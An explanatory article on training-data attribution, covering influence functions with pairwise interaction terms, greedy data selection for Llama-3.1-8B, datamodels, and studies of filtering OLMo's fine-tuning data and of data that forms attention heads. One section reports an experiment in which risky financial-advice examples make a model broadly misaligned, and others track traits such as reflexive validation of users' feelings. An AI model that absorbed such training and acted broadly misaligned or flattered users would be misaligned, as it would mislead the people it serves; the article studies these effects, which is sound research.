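*H*_f is the matrix of second derivatives of *f*. Substituting for δ gives

removal effect ≈ (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇*f*ᵀ*u*ᵢ + (1/2*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(*i*, *j*), where κ(*i*, *j*) = *u*ᵢᵀ*H*_f *u*ⱼ

The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second is the interaction term, which covers every pair in the group, including each example paired with itself. If *f* curves upwards in every direction, κ is positive for two examples that move the model in similar directions, zero for unrelated ones and negative for opposing ones. Adding the group instead of removing it reverses δ, which flips the sign of the first term but not the second, because δ appears twice in the second.

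#### Same labels and different labels

For a logistic regression with two classes, κ has a simple form:

κ(*a*, *b*) = (*p*ₐ − *y*ₐ)(*p*_b − *y*_b) × similarity(*x*ₐ, *x*_b)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of class 1, *y* is the label (0 or 1), and the similarity of the two inputs depends on the curvature of the training loss and of *f*. Suppose the model gives two very similar inputs a probability of 0.7. If both have label 1, the product of the first two factors is (−0.3)(−0.3) = 0.09. The positive κ raises the predicted loss, so the second example helps less than it would alone. If one has label 1 and the other has label 0, the product is (−0.3)(0.7) = −0.21, and the predicted benefit of using the pair together is greater than their separate scores imply.

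Heo and colleagues connect this to the familiar principle that similar examples from different classes help a classifier learn where the boundary lies. The algebra supports a weaker reading, that the two examples push the parameters in opposite directions, so adding both moves the model less than adding either one would suggest. Two exact copies with opposite labels also get a negative κ, even if one label is a mistake.

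The pattern extends to neural networks. Across three image datasets, the highest average κ values came from pairing a class with itself, and the lowest came from pairing different classes that look alike.

#### Where the correction breaks down

The interaction term corrects for the curvature of *f*, but the estimate of δ is still first-order. The ridge model shows how much this matters. The table starts with a model trained on one copy of the point, then adds more copies. The target is the squared error on that point, initially 0.25.

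| Copies added | True change in error | Sum of influences | With the interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.139 | −0.250 | −0.188 |
| 2 | −0.188 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| 4 | −0.222 | −1.000 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.242 | −2.250 | +2.813 |

The correction removes more than half of the error for one or two copies, but overshoots as the number of copies grows. With nine copies, it predicts that training on a point would make the model perform much worse on that point.

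The effect of removing copies is even harder to estimate. Removing all ten from the original ridge model raises the squared error by 0.992. Summing their influences gives a predicted increase of 0.015, and including the interaction term raises the prediction to only 0.022. Most of the redundancy here is in how the parameters respond, because each removal flattens the training loss and so increases the effect of the next. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues proposed a second-order estimate of the parameter shift. In this example, it raises the estimated shift from 0.083 to 0.158, but the true shift is 0.909.

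The interaction term can also have the wrong sign for removal. Suppose the right answer on the test point is 0, so the ten copies raise the error, and removing them lowers the squared error by 0.826. The sum predicts a fall of 0.150, and adding the interaction term reduces that to 0.143, which is further from the true value. In the ridge model each removal has a larger effect than the last, although Heo and colleagues describe the shrinkage as the diminishing returns of removing redundant examples.

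#### Greedy selection

Overshooting does less harm when the goal is to choose new training data, because a researcher usually wants to avoid near-copies anyway. The cost of adding candidate *i* to a set *S* is

*m*(*i* | *S*) = −(1/*n*)∇*f*ᵀ*u*ᵢ + (1/*n*²) *u*_Sᵀ*H*_f *u*ᵢ + (1/2*n*²) *u*ᵢᵀ*H*_f *u*ᵢ

where *u*_S is the sum of *u* over the examples already chosen. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute *u*ᵢ, *H*_f *u*ᵢ and the last term of the formula once for every candidate.
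2. Score every remaining candidate with *m*.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest score and add its *H*_f *u*ᵢ to a running total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is large enough.

Suppose candidates A and A′ are exact copies, each with a first term of −1.00, and B is unrelated, with a first term of −0.85. The last term is 0.10 for all three. The algorithm picks A first, with a score of −0.90. The middle term then adds 0.20 to the score of A′, raising it to −0.70, while B scores −0.75. The algorithm therefore picks B second, whereas a ranking by individual influence would have taken both copies.

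#### Agreement with retraining

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small network on MNIST digits, the same kind of network on FashionMNIST and on two regression datasets, and a larger image network on CIFAR-10. Each group held 400 examples (100 for the smallest dataset), consisting of a random example and its nearest neighbours by model output. For each model, they left out each of 50 groups in turn, retrained, and ranked the groups by the change in average test loss.

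Rank correlations between the summed influences and the true effects ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. The interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations, with gains of up to 0.67. Basu's correction was unstable, and two other attribution methods, TRAK and TracIn, did about as well as the plain sum.

This is good evidence that the method ranks groups better, but a rank correlation does not measure whether the estimates are the right size. The correlation would still be perfect if every estimate were a tenth of the true effect. The images within each group are also only loosely similar. For a classifier that is confident about most of its training images, the nearest neighbours by output are probably other confidently classified images of the same class, not near-copies of one image.

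#### Selecting data for Llama-3.1-8B

In the larger test, which was about data selection, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples, chosen separately for each of seven tasks from a pool of about 270,000. "Additive" is the same pipeline without the interaction term. LESS ranks examples by gradient similarity, and RDS+ and NV-Embed rank them by the similarity of their text representations to the target task. Scores are percentages, averaged over five runs.

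| Task | Random | Additive | LESS | RDS+ | NV-Embed | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 41.8 | **58.4** | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 24.7 | 8.4 | **30.9** |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 89.0 | **90.4** |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 | **63.4** |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 75.1 | **79.4** |
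| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.9 | **71.8** | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 57.6 | 76.5 | **79.9** |

The interaction method scored highest on five of the seven tasks and was the only one to beat random selection on all seven. The additive version did worse than random on six. The two differ only in the interaction term, so the additive version probably failed because its top-scoring examples were redundant. A smaller experiment on MNIST supports this explanation. When the budget was small, ranking by individual influence picked images from only a few digit classes, while the interaction method covered the classes as evenly as random selection did.

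AQuA questions have five options, so guessing scores about 20%. Scores below 9% suggest that the fine-tuned models often failed to give an answer in the expected form, so not every gap in the table reflects better reasoning. The interaction term adds very little computation. After 31 GPU-hours of work that the additive version also needs, the greedy search takes 0.07 GPU-hours for each task, while LESS needs 315 GPU-hours in total.

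### Datamodels, information loss and coverage

Influence functions extrapolate from one trained model, whereas *datamodels*, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, are fitted to the outputs of many. The researcher trains models on random subsets of the data, such as halves, and records each model's output on one query. A lasso regression then predicts that output from which examples each subset included. This takes an enormous amount of computation. Ilyas and colleagues trained about 300,000 small image classifiers for subsets of half of CIFAR-10. TRAK, from the same research group a year later, uses gradients to approximate the result with far fewer models.

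Near-duplicates do not cause the problem in this regression that correlated features cause in a probe, because the researcher draws the subsets at random and the presence of one copy is unrelated to the presence of another. But the regression predicts a group's effect by adding its members' weights, and this sum can be too small. In the ridge example with random halves, each of the ten copies gets a weight of 0.036, so the predicted fall in fit from removing all ten is 0.36, well under half of the true fall. If the researcher instead includes or excludes all ten copies together, as one column of the regression, that column's weight is the group effect.

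*Information loss* scores a subset by how much less certain a model trained without it would be about the answer. The ridge example can be treated as a Bayesian regression in which the noise and the prior both have a variance of 1. With *k* copies, the variance of the fitted parameter is 1/(1 + *k*), and the information lost by removing data is half the logarithm of the ratio of the new variance to the old. Removing one of ten copies loses 0.048 units and removing all ten loses 1.20, while the sum of ten single removals is only 0.48. The score therefore reflects the redundancy among the copies. But it measures certainty, not the direction of the answer, so in this regression ten copies with wrong labels would score the same as ten with correct ones.

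*Coverage-aware selection* addresses the separate problem of choosing which training examples to show a person. A reader who wants to know why a model gave an answer may have time for five examples, and the five with the most influence could be reposts of one article. One solution is to split the answer into claims, score how strongly each training example supports each claim, and credit a set of examples only with its best score for each claim. A second copy of an article then adds nothing. For measures with this kind of diminishing return, a greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. The resulting list is a summary rather than a set of causes, because an omitted repost may have influenced the model as much as the one shown. It therefore helps to state how many near-copies each example represents.

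### Filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data

A direct test of group attribution is to remove the examples that a method identifies as responsible and then retrain. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a 2026 Alignment Forum study by Rosser and Lee, applied this test to OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training data. OLMo's developers first pretrain it on general text, then "mid-train" it on 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. Next, they apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations.

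Rosser and Lee made a cheaper version of the SFT stage. Starting from the mid-trained model, they trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 conversations, a 1% sample of the original SFT data. They then studied seven behaviours that were more common after SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political positions
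- giving answers that favour the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 questions and a scoring guide, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. They ranked all 25,000 conversations with four kinds of attribution method. The first was EK-FAC, an influence function with an efficient approximation of the Hessian. The second was a linear probe trained to separate synthetic answers that strongly show the behaviour from answers that strongly avoid it. The third compared the shift SFT causes in the model's activations on a training conversation with the shift it causes on questions that elicit the behaviour. In the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash read and scored every conversation.

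#### Removing the top 10%

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of conversations for each behaviour, retrained, and compared the result with removing a random 10%. Targeted removal clearly reduced only refusal. For the other behaviours, no method reliably beat random removal, and removing 25% instead of 10% made little difference. The probe for ethical frameworks seemed to succeed, but the resulting model also resembled the mid-trained model on every other behaviour, so the fine-tuning run had probably gone badly.

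Removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the conversations contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

Two further experiments did not depend on the rankings. In the first, Rosser and Lee trained one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, although formatting and validating feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. In the second, they deleted the bold markers from the training data, and the model used bold in as many answers as before.

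The scores are fairly noisy, so the study could not detect small effects. If a behaviour appears in about half of 100 answers, two identical models can differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance. The study can therefore rule out that filtering 10% would eliminate these behaviours, but not that it would reduce them modestly.

#### Poor attribution

The simplest explanation is that the methods chose the wrong conversations. Rosser and Lee tested this on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Then, for each method, they removed the 6,000 it ranked highest.

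| Method | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe work well here, so the methods probably do not all fail. EK-FAC hardly beat random removal, even though it removed more risky examples than the activation method. The result evidently depends on which examples remain as well as how many.

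However, the test was much easier than the main study. Half of the data was harmful, it all concerned one topic, and Rosser and Lee removed half of the dataset instead of 10%. The judge's instructions may also have suited the main study poorly. For every behaviour, the judge had to ignore a conversation's topic and look for signs of compliance, deference and hedging. Those signs have little to do with bold text, and a judge looking for them could rank a deferential answer about software above one that tells a distressed user their feelings are valid.

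Poor attribution cannot explain the result of the bold-text experiment, because removing every bold marker does not require ranking the training examples. But one commenter on the study reported that removing bold from the right data did help in a quick replication, which they warned could contain subtle errors. The commenter suggested that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding data, although the study describes the edit as covering the training data in general.

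#### Redundant data

A second explanation is that far more conversations teach each behaviour than any filter removes. In the ridge example with ten copies, removing eight still leaves 73% of the original fit. If 250 conversations taught a model to validate feelings and 50 were enough, a method could find 80% of the 250, and removing those would still appear to have no effect because 50 would remain.

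For both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee removed more and more data, either in the judge's order or at random, and the behaviour declined at the same rate in both cases. This would be expected if the cause were spread evenly over the dataset. It would also be expected if less training made the model a worse assistant, and Rosser and Lee note that models with lower behaviour scores often gave fewer usable answers.

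Coding problems seldom discuss politics or feelings, so this explanation fits the coding-only result only if the signal is something subtle that most of the conversations share. Another commenter compared this with an earlier study in which a trait survived the removal of every example that seemed to carry it, and suggested that features evoking a certain persona are spread through the text in ways people cannot recognise. Someone replied that the signal in that study may be subtle but meaningful, so that an expert on the subject could find it in each document.

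#### Traits already in the base model

Rosser and Lee favour a third explanation for most of the behaviours, which is that the mid-trained model can already act as an assistant with these traits and SFT of almost any kind makes it do so more consistently. Mid-training included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that OLMo's developers also used for part of the SFT data.

The mid-trained model gave a usable, in-role answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the SFT. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model for every behaviour, and for some the gap disappeared. A clear gap remained for formatting, refusal and validating feelings. The comparison of usable answers rests on very few cases, because only 4% to 30% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable, or roughly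 4 to 30 answers per behaviour.

They also repeated the SFT on the model from before mid-training, with four times as much training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. This supports the base-model explanation as a partial one. The commenter who replicated the bold-text experiment also found that the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of answers when given a chat format, rather than the 29% that Rosser and Lee had measured.

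Other companies' results are consistent with traits forming early but do not prove it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT together rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. This leaves open how much each contributes. Filtering data before pretraining can work to some extent. When Anthropic researchers removed potentially harmful documents from a pretraining dataset and trained new models from scratch, accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance.

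No single explanation fits all seven behaviours. Refusal seems to depend on a limited set of SFT conversations, since coding data did not produce it, filtering reduced it, and adding the top-ranked 25% of conversations to the coding data restored it. Validating feelings is the hardest to explain. SFT seems to teach it, which counts against the base-model explanation, but filtering did not remove it. Redundant data or poor attribution could explain this.

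#### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could plant a harmless habit in a known set of conversations, such as ending answers to cookery questions with a proverb, and write each example differently so that no single phrase identifies them. The three explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Remove the examples a method selects | Remove a random 90% of the planted examples | Remove all planted examples |
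|---|---|---|---|
| Poor attribution | Habit stays | Habit weakens | Habit disappears |
| Redundant data | Habit stays | Habit stays | Habit disappears |
| Trait already in the base model | Habit stays | Habit stays | Habit stays |

The third row needs a second base model whose mid-training data already included the habit. Varying the number of planted examples from 25 to 2,500 would show how many the model needs and how complete a filter has to be. The financial-advice test already provides the last-column result for one behaviour, since removing every harmful example eliminated the misalignment. It did not include a random 90% removal, so it cannot show how redundant those examples were.

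### Training data and the formation of attention heads

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) asked which pretraining examples cause particular attention heads to form, and found that removing a small share of the data had a clear effect. They studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

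Their method modifies the influence function by replacing the loss on a test question with a score for how well one attention head performs its function. For induction heads, this score is how strongly the head promotes the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. The method also restricts the gradients and the Hessian to that head's own parameters, which greatly reduces the computation but omits effects that reach the head through earlier parts of the model.

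Chen and colleagues applied this to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored every training sample in the period when the heads emerge, then retrained the models over that period, either ignoring the gradients from the highest-scoring samples (up to 10% of the total) or inserting extra copies of those samples. Ignoring the gradients delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made them form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

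The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX and XML markup, program code, database records and meaningless strings that repeat a few characters. This is partly because the score rewards a head for continuing repetitions, but such text did speed up the heads' development in the retraining. High-scoring samples for different induction heads overlapped heavily, and using one head's samples also changed the other heads.

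Experiments with synthetic data supported the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10–16% in the four models. At 100,000 samples, however, natural high-influence text worked better than synthetic text. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of patterns used to generate the synthetic samples.

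#### Why removal worked here

The contrast with OLMo is smaller than it first appears because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues tracked how quickly a head formed. Their models eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples, and induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of samples. They call the influential samples necessary for the heads to develop, but their results show only that the samples affected how quickly the heads developed.

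They propose that a head forms once enough signal has accumulated, and that influential samples supply it faster. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. If influence simply added up, deleting them could double the time a head needs to form, while deleting a random 10% would lengthen it by only about 11%. The difference between the two deletions would be large if measured midway between those two formation times, but almost absent long afterwards. Rosser and Lee measured behaviour only at the end of fine-tuning.

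Another difference is that the Pythia models did not yet have working induction heads when the deletion began, whereas OLMo may already have had most of the behaviours. A head's score is also a precise quantity with a gradient, so the influence function can target the same quantity the researchers later measure. "Presenting both sides" has no such formula, so an attribution method has to use a stand-in, such as the probability of a few sample answers.

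Chen and colleagues also computed influence scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those models required too much compute, so the evidence from deletion comes only from models of up to 160 million parameters. Repeating the OLMo filtering and grading the model at regular intervals during fine-tuning would be one way to connect the two studies with less compute. If targeted removal delayed a behaviour more than random removal did, the attribution method would have identified real causes, even if both models ended up behaving the same way.
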